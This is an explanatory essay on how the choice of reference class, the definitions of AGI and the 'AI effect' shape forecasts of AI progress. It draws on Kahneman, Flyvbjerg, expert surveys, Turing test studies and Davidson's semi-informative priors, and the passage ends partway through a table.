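# How the choice of reference class shapes arguments about the pace of AI progress

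## Reference classes and the problem of choosing one

Reference class forecasting means predicting an outcome from what happened in similar past cases. Those cases are the reference class, and how often or how fast the outcome occurred among them is the base rate. People who argue about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on such comparisons because many of them want to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and AGI has never existed. The term usually means AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. So they look at chess programs, electricity, or the growth of computing power, and they get very different forecasts depending on which they choose.

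Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how fast it will progress, only because they compare it to different technologies. Suppose both accept that AI systems have passed a long run of tests within a few years, that companies are spending heavily on them, and that the systems still make mistakes no competent person would make. One thinks of chess programs, which also used to blunder but went from beating amateurs to beating the world champion in 1997, and then improved well beyond that. This person concludes that AI will soon outdo the best people in one field after another. The other thinks of expert systems, programs that firms bought in the 1980s to imitate specialists by following hand-written rules. Those also attracted plenty of money and did well on chosen problems, but mistakes outside those problems were so costly to fix that many buyers gave up. This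 person concludes that AI will disappoint and that the enthusiasts are decades too early.

### The curriculum committee

The standard illustration of the method is a failure by people who studied judgment for a living. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum in judgment and decision making. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the team included teachers, psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to give the Ministry a finished draft. The estimates centred on two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

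Kahneman next asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated this team slightly below average. Fox had known all of this when he wrote down much the same estimate as everyone else. The team carried on anyway. In an earlier account by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, reproduced in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, the members quietly stopped discussing the forecast, though all of them had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting. They finished eight years later, by which time the Ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

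Kahneman and Amos Tversky later named the two ways of thinking in this story. The inside view is a forecast from the details of the case itself. The team took this view when it counted its planned chapters and extrapolated from the two it had written, which were the easy ones and were written when commitment was at its peak. The outside view is a forecast from the outcomes of similar cases. Those outcomes already reflect delays from things like divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles, so the forecaster doesn't need to predict the particular ones that will slow this project down.

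An outside view is supposed to be the starting point of a forecast, which details can then change. If you know only that a woman lives in New York City, you should guess that her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you should guess higher. Kahneman calls the first guess a baseline prediction and says it should be the anchor for later adjustments. In debates about AI, it helps to use "anchor" more broadly, for any past case, class or trend from which a forecast starts, because many of these starting points are not reference classes.

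Kahneman claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, which in this case was nowhere near two years. He calls the close match between Fox's seven to ten years and the actual eight "surely a fluke", and one expert's recollections are poor data. It also matters that the class took no effort to choose. The team was writing a curriculum, Fox knew of other teams that had done the same, and everyone in the room could tell what finishing meant.

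### From anecdote to procedure

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the costs of large construction projects, turned the idea into a working method. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, that roads ran over by 20.4% and bridges and tunnels by 33.8%, and that forecasts did not improve over seventy years. Errors caused by poor data would probably have scattered around zero, but costs were consistently underestimated. Flyvbjerg attributes this to optimism and to deliberate understatement by people who wanted their projects approved. Past outcomes reflect both causes, so a forecast based on them corrects for both without anyone having to work out which was to blame.

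Flyvbjerg's procedure has three steps:

1. Identify a class of past, similar projects, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Establish the probability distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the new project with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The reference class for roads contained 172 completed projects. Because 80% of them finished no more than 32% over budget, a planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overrun should add 32% to the estimate. A planner who will accept an even chance should add 15%. The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was in 2004, when the consultants Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated £255 million and added 25% for surprises, making about £320 million. Based on past rail projects, the budget needed to be £357 million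 for an even chance of avoiding an overrun and £400 million for an 80% chance.

Some of the evidence for the method comes from experiments. In one study, students starting college expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers, which is impossible for the group as a whole. Other students in the same subject first answered questions about their own entrance scores and their peers' scores, and their expectations were 20% lower. These were still too high, but the only change was that the students had considered the group before predicting their own performance.

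Flyvbjerg names two limits of the outside view, both relevant to AI. It can miss extreme outcomes, meaning those with no precedent, and the right reference class is harder to choose for "new and unfamiliar technologies". Flyvbjerg doesn't consider the second limit much of a handicap in practice, since most projects that are new to the people running them use technology that is well known elsewhere.

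### One event, many classes

Flyvbjerg's own categories show how classification can change a forecast. They put guided buses on wheels under roads and guided buses on tracks under rail. If a scheme has an estimated cost of £100 million and the acceptable risk of overrun is 50%, it needs a budget of £115 million as a road project or £140 million as a rail project. The classification determines the budget before anyone has examined the scheme, yet somebody could reasonably argue that a guided bus on tracks has more in common with a guided bus on wheels than with a high-speed train, which is also in the rail class.

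Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the modern discussion of it goes back to Hans Reichenbach. Any single event belongs to indefinitely many classes, and an outcome may have a different frequency in each. The mathematics of probability does not single out any of these frequencies as the real probability for that event. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. Other doctors might have sorted patients differently and given her a different figure.

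Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This helps, but it often fails to single out one class. There may be good figures for women with the mutation and for women with a certain family history, but none for women with both. Narrowing also leaves less data, and a class that shares every feature of the case contains only the case itself. Flyvbjerg's "broad enough" and "narrow enough" describe the same tension and leave the balance to judgment. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, says that finding the right class "involves both art and science".

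Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem arise not only for people who define probability as a frequency but also for the other main accounts, including those on which a probability is a degree of belief. The versions of these accounts that avoid the problem do so by leaving it largely unexplained why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, so that a patient has no single chance of cancer, only a chance given a particular description. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but Hájek concedes that a practical question remains, because a patient deciding on surgery still needs to know which conditional probability to act on.

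The blog post *The reference class problem and its implications for project management* (2010) seems to overstate the problem for roads and railways when it calls Flyvbjerg's technique "fatally afflicted" by it. The UK Department for Transport fixed its categories in advance, after statistical tests suggested that the projects within each carried similar risks, and then applied them to everybody, so promoters could not pick a more favourable class for a favourite project. The protection against bias comes as much from this arrangement as from the statistics, and it disappears when forecasters choose a class themselves with a conclusion already in mind.

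### Why AI is a hard case

AI has no agreed reference class, and it is not obvious what it should be. AI might belong with past technologies, long-running research programmes, or earlier AI systems. Some people would rather compare it to the arrival of a new intelligent species, which has few known precedents. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) opens with someone's remark that, since no one has ever seen a takeoff to AGI, any attempt to understand one has to rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thinks the reverse is true, because the outside view would work well if we had a record of past takeoffs. The lack of precedents may be a reason to distrust detailed scenarios about AI, but it does not make a loose comparison more reliable.

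The outcome is also in dispute. Fox could say which teams had finished because a finished textbook is easy to recognise, but people disagree about what would count as AGI and whether past successes, such as the chess programs, were steps towards it. Without an agreed outcome, forecasters can't count how often it has occurred, even in a good reference class.

AI progress is also a single case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* finds that the problem is milder when statisticians predict many individual probabilities together, but that purely statistical tools can't solve it for a single individual. Höltgen's account helps explain why. A set of predictions is calibrated when the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur, and calibration is what makes probabilities useful. Forecasters can check this over a hundred road schemes, and savings on some schemes can pay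 for overruns on others. For a single event, the only calibrated predictions are 0 and 1, so no outcome could show that a forecast of 30% was right. At best, one can judge the method that produced the 30% by its results on other questions, which again requires deciding which questions are similar enough.

### Analogies and trends

Much of what passes for reference class forecasting in AI is something else. Three kinds of reasoning need keeping apart:

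- A reference class forecast needs enough past cases to yield a base rate: collect the technologies that researchers set out to build, count how many arrived within fifty years, and apply the proportion to AGI.
- An analogy compares AI with one or a few cases, such as electricity. It can suggest what to look for, for instance a long delay before factories reorganise around a new machine, but one case has no frequency.
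- Trend extrapolation continues a measured series, such as the compute (the amount of calculation) that goes into training AI systems. It can rest on excellent data and still depend on an assumption that the cause of the trend will persist, and that the series measures what the forecaster cares about.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo complains that people call many different things "the outside view". These include deferring to expert surveys, intuitively averaging several methods, adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction. A similar list for "inside view" includes detailed causal models and deference to a few trusted people. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines is on both lists. Kokotajlo's impression is that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

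The confusion matters because reference class forecasting has earned a good reputation, both in experiments like the one with the students and in studies of people who predict world events unusually well. Kokotajlo thinks this reputation is "illicitly transferred" to the other items on the list. Somebody who suspects that AI researchers are too excited, and so adds ten years to a forecast, may call that taking the outside view. But both the ten years and the choice of which bias to correct came from intuition, whereas reference class forecasting bases the correction on past outcomes. Kokotajlo does not object to reference classes, analogies or trends, but proposes dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the method, so that others can ask which reference class was used and argue about the answer. Tom Davidson's work on AI timelines, for example, answers that question by setting out four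 reference classes.

*Taboo "Outside View"* drew objections in later reader reviews. One reviewer thought a permanent ban on the term was far too strong, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" and nobody proposes giving those up. This reviewer thought it would be enough to pause and ask what one means. Another liked the post and agreed that "outside view" overstated the strength of at least one popular argument about AI, but kept using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" because they seemed to mark a real difference. For this reviewer, outside reasoning looks at patterns and the general shape of things, inside reasoning looks at mechanisms, and knowing which one an argument relies on helps clarify its purpose.

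That is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but it concedes the point that worried Kokotajlo most. The same reviewer says the label doesn't imply that outside views have science behind them, or that any question has only one. The remaining disagreement is about whether people can keep using the phrase without implying those things. An older post, *Model Combination and Adjustment*, had already suggested a way to avoid the second implication by saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". This is the right habit when discussing AI, because someone who starts with chess as a reference class and someone who starts with expert systems are both taking an outside view.

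Anyone forecasting AI from precedent first has to define the outcome, which is difficult partly because people tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The next step is to make a forecast from each of the usual reference classes and judge in which direction it is likely to err. These classes are past technologies taken together, games and mathematics, expert systems, electricity and the industrial revolution, computing power, and scores on AI tests. The forecaster then has to combine the forecasts and check whether any class was picked for the answer it gives. Finally, the forecaster can compare the results with what had happened by late 2026.

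## Deciding what counts as AI, and the "AI effect"

Before choosing a comparison, a forecaster has to decide which event to forecast. With AI, two descriptions that sound like the same event can lead to forecasts decades apart.

### How much the wording moves the date

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The survey defined what people usually mean by AGI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, the survey asked respondents to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility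 rather than adoption.

| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines could take over every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, so that year isn't quite the median researcher's answer, though people often quote it that way.

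The definitions don't explain a gap of 69 years. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already be able to take over every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know the cause. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't specific to one sample. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another is that respondents asked about occupations had just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or answered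 about adoption despite the instruction to consider feasibility.

The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Respondents who named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away on average. The answers of those who instead gave probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so the team weighted them equally.

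The forecast for "every task" moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which both ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Changing the wording from "task" to "occupation" moved it by 69 years. The gap is much smaller for early arrival, since the dates given a 10% chance are only ten years apart. The wording therefore matters less to someone concerned about the risk of very early arrival than to someone who wants a central estimate.

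### Capability, deployment and social effect

Forecasts also differ in how far along the road from laboratory to economy they look. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate three stages:

- Capability: a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
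- Deployment: widely used products or workflows include the ability.
- Societal transformation: the ability measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security.

Computer scientists usually forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists usually forecast its social effects. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

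The stages are easy to mix up. The RAND review describes the survey's "full automation of labor" as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording ruled out the deployment requirement. If careful readers make this mistake, some respondents probably did too.

Specifying the stage of AI progress also narrows the choice of comparison. Chess programs are evidence about how fast a capability can appear, but they are little help in estimating how long firms take to reorganise around one. Electricity is more useful for estimating that delay than for predicting how fast a capability will appear. When one person cites chess and another cites electricity, they are often forecasting different events.

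Sarma and colleagues don't think definitions account for all the disagreement. They report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

### Where the AI effect comes from

People tend to stop counting an ability as AI, or as intelligence, once machines have it. This AI effect can change the record of past successes even with a fixed outcome. The mathematician Alan Turing described something like it in a 1948 report. If we can explain and predict how a machine behaves, Turing wrote, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in it. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), this helps explain why Turing wanted ordinary people as judges in his test of machine intelligence, since experts would tend to explain the intelligence away. People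 make the opposite mistake when they see intelligence in a program that has hardly any. This is called the ELIZA effect, after a simple rule-based chatbot of the 1960s.

According to Wikipedia's *AI effect*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's practical successes and leave AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved.

The most quoted version is Tesler's theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler says in his *CV* that this is a misquotation. His original wording, from about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and it was about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. Those people conclude that if a machine or an animal can do something, it doesn't require intelligence.

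The two wordings describe different problems for a forecaster. In the popular wording, the meaning of "AI" changes, so a working program for reading printed text becomes ordinary software and drops out of the list of AI's achievements. In the original wording, the goal changes. If "intelligence" means whatever machines have not yet done, nobody will ever agree that they have reached human-level intelligence.

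People often credit John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", with saying similarly that nobody calls a thing AI any more once it works. We seem to know the remark mainly from other people's retellings, so it is weaker evidence than Tesler's own account.

Some of the effect comes from the definitions that researchers chose. Elaine Rich defined AI as research on getting computers to do whatever humans currently do better. As *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) points out, what this definition covers depends on where humans happen to be ahead. A task therefore stops counting as AI once computers match humans at it, even if no one is biased.

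Outside the field, people who discount an AI achievement usually object to the program's method. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, observed that when a computer does something that would require thought from a person, people tend to call it a superficial imitation of thinking. After the program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, an essay in The American Scholar argued that the computer "does not play chess at all".

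### Whether people really downgrade what machines can do

All of this is testimony, mostly from people who build AI and may feel they get too little credit. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the closest thing to a direct experiment, by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. They listed 20 human attributes. People share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. About 800 people then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

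The people who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. The researchers had predicted that they would also rate the shared ones, such as logic and language, as less essential, but they did not. Santoro and Monin report that this pattern held across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. They also call it the "AI effect", but it differs from McCorduck's because people did not devalue the abilities that machines share.

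The experiments measured what people consider essential to being human, which differs from what they count as intelligence. They also tested the effect of only one short article, in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar. A real downgrade might take years and come from daily use.

Other studies find that people value work less when they believe a machine made it. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, *Defending humankind* found that people judged the same artwork less creative, and liked it less, when it was labeled as AI-made. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which American and Dutch workers saw three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half were told that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half that AI had. Crediting AI made the task seem modestly less meaningful, and participants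 were 13% less likely to offer a slogan of their own, according to Nikolova. These results concern who gets credit for a piece of work, and they don't show that anyone came to regard painting or writing slogans as an unintelligent activity.

By contrast, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports that people became less inclined to think that features of mind belong only to humans after being exposed to language models.

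Nobody seems to have tested the downgrading half of the AI effect directly, by measuring how much intelligence people think a particular task needs before and after they learn that machines can do it. The evidence is therefore historical examples, which show that people downgrade tasks this way, but not how often, or whether the public does it as much as critics of AI do.

### What relabelling does to a track record

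Even occasional relabelling can badly distort a base rate. Suppose researchers list 20 problems that everyone agrees would need artificial intelligence. Thirty years later, machines have solved 14 of them, and people now call the solutions search, scheduling or text recognition. Only the six unsolved problems are still known as AI problems. Someone who then looks up "the problems of AI" finds those six and reports a success rate of 0 in 6, although the rate on the original list was 14 in 20, or 70%.

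No longer counting problems as AI once they are solved is a selection error, because whether a problem stays in the reference class depends on its outcome. The remaining class is as misleading as a hospital's records would be if the hospital deleted those of every patient who recovered.

Correcting the error doesn't make 70% the right forecast for the other six problems. They remain unsolved after thirty years of attempts, so they are probably harder than the 14 that were solved. Some of those 14 solutions may also do less than the people who wrote the list intended. The full list is still the better starting point, and unlike the shortened list, it shows how long each solved problem took.

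People who judge AI by the shortened list often conclude that it has failed. *A.I. Has Grown Up and Left Home*, an essay in Nautilus, begins with a computer science professor telling a class that the history of AI "is a history of failure". There were real failures, including Turing's expectation that machines would be thinking by 2000. But reading printed text and recognising speech were also once core problems of AI, and by the time machines could do them reliably, people considered them ordinary engineering.

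Enthusiasts make the opposite selection by collecting claims that machines would never do something, crossing out the ones that machines have since done, and concluding that doubters are always wrong. Such a list leaves out the claims of impossibility that still stand and the enthusiasts' own failed predictions. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* describes two of those predictions. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, said that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". Around the same time, Herbert Simon promised that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

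Writing the list first and not changing it avoids both errors. Grace and colleagues did this with the individual tasks in their survey, keeping every task from 2016 in the 2023 version whether or not they thought machines had already achieved it.

### The Turing test as a case of moved goalposts

The Turing test is the best place to check whether people move the goalposts, because it is old, famous and fairly specific. In the game Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both of which try to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

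Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which first circulated in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, the interrogator held two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which partner was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each. Some models had only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

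| Machine | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

LLaMa with the persona had a score statistically indistinguishable from chance (50%), so it passed. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. A 50% score could also mean that the interrogators were guessing, so the researchers included the chatbot ELIZA as a check. The interrogators usually identified it as the machine, so they were paying some attention. In a second study, every game lasted the full 15 minutes, and interrogators still picked the newer GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games.

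The standard for passing the Turing test is less settled than headlines suggest. Turing also wrote that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a prediction, not the pass mark. Even GPT-4.5 without the persona met this looser standard, since interrogators were right 64% of the time, but it clearly failed the standard of indistinguishability. Forecasters should record Turing's prediction as having come true about 25 years late, whatever the test turns out to measure.

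After machines passed the Turing test, Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that AI can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so "the real issue isn't raw brainpower", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. This is a clear example of the AI effect, because once machines became good at what Turing wanted to test for, people began to interpret the test as measuring something else.

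But the experiment's results give reasons for the new reading. Only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined, while 61% included small talk. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. A machine that seems too clever is easier to identify, so a high score shows how well it imitates a person, which includes hiding what it knows. Jones and Bergen argue against the conclusion that the models won by mere tricks, because each win meant seeming more human than an actual person, but they accept that the models needed to be told how to do this.

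Long before a machine passed the test, critics argued that it might be too easy, because human judges are fallible and readily see minds in simple programs. Someone who said this in 1990 and repeats it now hasn't changed their standard. The charge of moving the goalposts does apply to people who treated the test as decisive until a machine passed it.

Later studies have narrowed what a pass establishes without overturning the result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) points out that the successful models had been tested in English, with participants in the United States and an elaborate prompt written by researchers. It also reports that a model passed in Finnish, which removes one of those limits. Passing has been harder in speech, where *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that listeners judged the best voice system human in about 38% of cases in English, compared with 87% for human speakers.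 *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) identifies a more basic problem, which is that the standard test can't distinguish a machine whose messages contain no clue to its nature from one whose clues the interrogator misses.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

The same argument is now going on about AGI, a vaguer goal. The researcher Helen Toner has suggested that the term was useful around 2006, when it marked a contrast with systems that did one job, such as filtering spam. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so someone who still uses the 2006 contrast can reasonably say that general AI is here.

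The answer also depends on how AI is defined. The RAND review lists several definitions, including doing most economically valuable work at or above human level, matching the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. One test scores models against a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, got 57%, with long-term memory among the serious gaps. A score like this is more informative than a yes or no because it can show movement towards a fixed target, but it still depends on the choice of domains and weights.

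Sceptics also have a questionable record of explaining away AI successes. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that OpenAI's o3 model is not AGI, sets out the usual reasons for denying that a successful program is intelligent. These are that the program tried a vast number of possibilities, that the intelligence belonged to its programmers, or that the program would fail if someone changed the task slightly. Only the last is a prediction about performance, which one can test by changing the task. The first two are compatible with any result, so they don't help decide whether a milestone has been reached.

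A good general reply to the charge of moving goalposts is that passing a test can reveal that the test was weaker than people thought. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) says that raising the bar acknowledges that "solving a problem does not imply that it was solved using general intelligence". People once assumed that a machine could win at chess only if it had abilities that carried over to many other tasks. That turned out to be false, so dropping chess as a sign of general intelligence corrected a mistake.

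Critics who drop a test for AI may be correcting a mistake or making an excuse, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 borrows an answer from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe kept adding circles to their model, but the additions only fitted old observations and predicted nothing new. By analogy, a critic who drops a test should say what ability the systems that passed it lacked, and offer a new test that would detect that ability. The ARC-AGI puzzles, whose makers publish a harder version as models catch up with the last one, meet this standard.

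That seems right as a rule for judging critics, but it doesn't correct the track record. A test disappears from the list whether researchers retire it for excellent reasons or out of pride. Whoever is counting should mark the old test as passed, with the date, and add the new test as a separate entry.

Another complaint is that people now use the term "AI" too loosely. During the periods of disappointment known as AI winters, researchers sometimes avoided the words "artificial intelligence", whereas companies now apply them to all sorts of products. This is the AI effect in reverse. It could make adoption look faster than it is if the label spreads to software firms were already using.

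Financial considerations, as well as marketing, have stretched the meaning of "AGI". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reports that leaked documents showed OpenAI had formally defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A profit target partly reflects demand for a product, but gives little information about which tasks it can do. By early 2026 several executives had backed away from the term. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term", and Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei called it outdated. This is poor evidence for Gizmodo's conclusion that language models can't reach AGI, though the conclusion may be right. People would also drop a vague word if their systems had met some versions of it and not others. OpenAI moved to talking about AI that can do research autonomously, which is easier to check.

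Forecasting platforms loosen the term for a more respectable reason. They need verifiable criteria, which are usually narrower than what people have in mind. On Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues warn that the platform's questions set a lower bar than many definitions and that narrower targets probably bring the dates forward. Comparing 2033 with the survey's 2047 therefore partly means comparing two different events.

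## Turning past technologies into a probability

After defining the event and making an honest list of past cases, a forecaster still has to turn the list into a probability. Probably the most thorough attempt to do this for AGI is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), published by Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Davidson uses the usual definition of AGI, but adds that the program or programs must cost no more than a human doing the same work.

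Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that people usually treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asks what probability they should give, at the end of 2020, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He deliberately leaves out evidence such as chess programs and language models to get a starting point that a forecaster can then adjust, much as Kahneman adjusts a guess about a woman's height.

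### Laplace's rule

By the end of 2020, there had been 64 years without AGI. Using that base rate of 0 in 64 as the yearly probability would imply that AGI is impossible, as is anything else that hasn't happened yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the opposite problem of how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after three sunrises in three days, the chance of a fourth is 4/5 instead of 1.

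If each year counts as one attempt at AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. If 2021 fails, it gives 1/67 for 2022, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The rule that gives this 20% also gives absurd answers for the early years. Before the first attempt, the record contains only the imaginary success and failure, so the chance of AGI in the first year of research is 50%, and the chance within ten years is 91%. Anyone in 1956 who knew that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year would have rejected both figures. The 20% is flawed too, because the rule reaches it by starting from the same 50% and adjusting for 64 years of failure.

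The answers also depend on how long the forecaster assumes each attempt lasts. The chance of AGI within the first ten years rises to 99% if an attempt lasts a month and falls to 83% if it lasts two years.

In effect, the rule gives anything that has lasted a certain time an even chance of lasting about as long again. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson imagines someone using it to guess that a month-old building will stand for about another month. The guess is silly because we know how long buildings usually last. We also know something about how long ambitious research takes, and reference classes are a way to use that knowledge.

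### The four inputs

Davidson's method keeps Laplace's arithmetic but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule, applied as above, takes for granted:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone tried. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes is how many imaginary successes the record starts with. The more there are, the less each real failure lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule uses one.
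- The start date is when failures begin to count. Years before it reveal little about the difficulty of AGI, because nobody was seriously trying to build it.
- The trial definition is what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a given increase in research effort.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the number of virtual successes is v, and n attempts have failed so far, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(N + n/v). With one virtual success this becomes 1/(N + n), which is Laplace's rule when N is 2.

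Davidson's central choice is N = 300, with one virtual success. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/364, and the chance that all sixteen years to 2036 fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. There is a shortcut: the chance of success within the next k years is k/(N + n + k − 1), here 16/379. The choice of N also has a simple meaning. It implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 attempts, so a forecaster who picks 1/300 is saying that, as things looked in 1956, AGI was as likely as not to take about three centuries.

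The formula shows how much weight to give the popular argument that people have been trying and failing to build AGI for decades. With N = 300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% therefore can't be relying mainly on those failures, and must have other evidence or have thought from the start that AGI would be extremely hard. The failures matter more to forecasters who started out more optimistic, since a first-trial probability of 1/50 falls to 1/114 over the same period.

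The number of virtual successes represents how sure the forecaster was of the initial estimate. Suppose the initial chance is 1/100 per attempt and a hundred attempts then fail. The estimate drops to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/200 is about right. A hundred straight failures would be somewhat surprising if the chance really were 1/100 each time, since that would happen only about 37% of the time. He generally uses one virtual success but treats a half as plausible, and using a half lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%.

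The first-trial probability matters far more. With the other inputs fixed, 1/1000 gives a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036, 1/100 gives 8.9%, and 1/50 gives 12%. One argument against much higher values is that they seem to make a short history of failure far too strong as evidence that AGI is impossible. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise assumes a first-trial probability of 1/10. After 64 failures, the chance that AGI is impossible should rise to 67%. With 1/300, it rises only to 23%.

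### Finding the rate

Davidson considered four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036, calculated by putting each rate into the formula with one virtual success, a start in 1956 and no AGI by the end of 2020.

| Reference class | Implied first-trial probability | Chance by 2036 | How informative, in Davidson's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
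| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most informative |
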